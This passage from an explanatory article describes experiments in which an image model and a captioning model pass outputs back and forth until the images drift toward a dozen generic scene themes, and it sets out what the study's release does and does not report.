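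The loop therefore favors scenes that are easy to describe and redraw, such as a stormy lighthouse, since a short caption is enough to produce another one. SDXL would not necessarily draw a lighthouse in response to an unrelated prompt, so the 12 themes are not a list of the model's ordinary defaults. Hintze attributes the themes largely to what people choose to photograph. The experiment involved no retraining, so the models were not learning from their own output.

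Another loop settled much sooner. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), which used prompts and photographs related to facial emotions, the similarity between successive images was generally above 0.75 from the second round on. This shows that each loop had stopped changing much, but not that different loops had reached the same place. When Hintze and his colleagues ran loops for up to 1,000 rounds, some images suddenly switched from a stable theme to another generic one after several hundred rounds.

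The themes are kinds of scene, not famous works. A well-known painting could in principle persist through the loop if the describing model named it and the image model could reproduce it from the name, but the release mentions no such case. The release also mentions no search of the training data, so an individual cathedral or lighthouse could still resemble a particular photograph. It reports no comparison between guidance settings or between tuned and untuned models, so we can't tell from it whether sharpening speeds up the drift.
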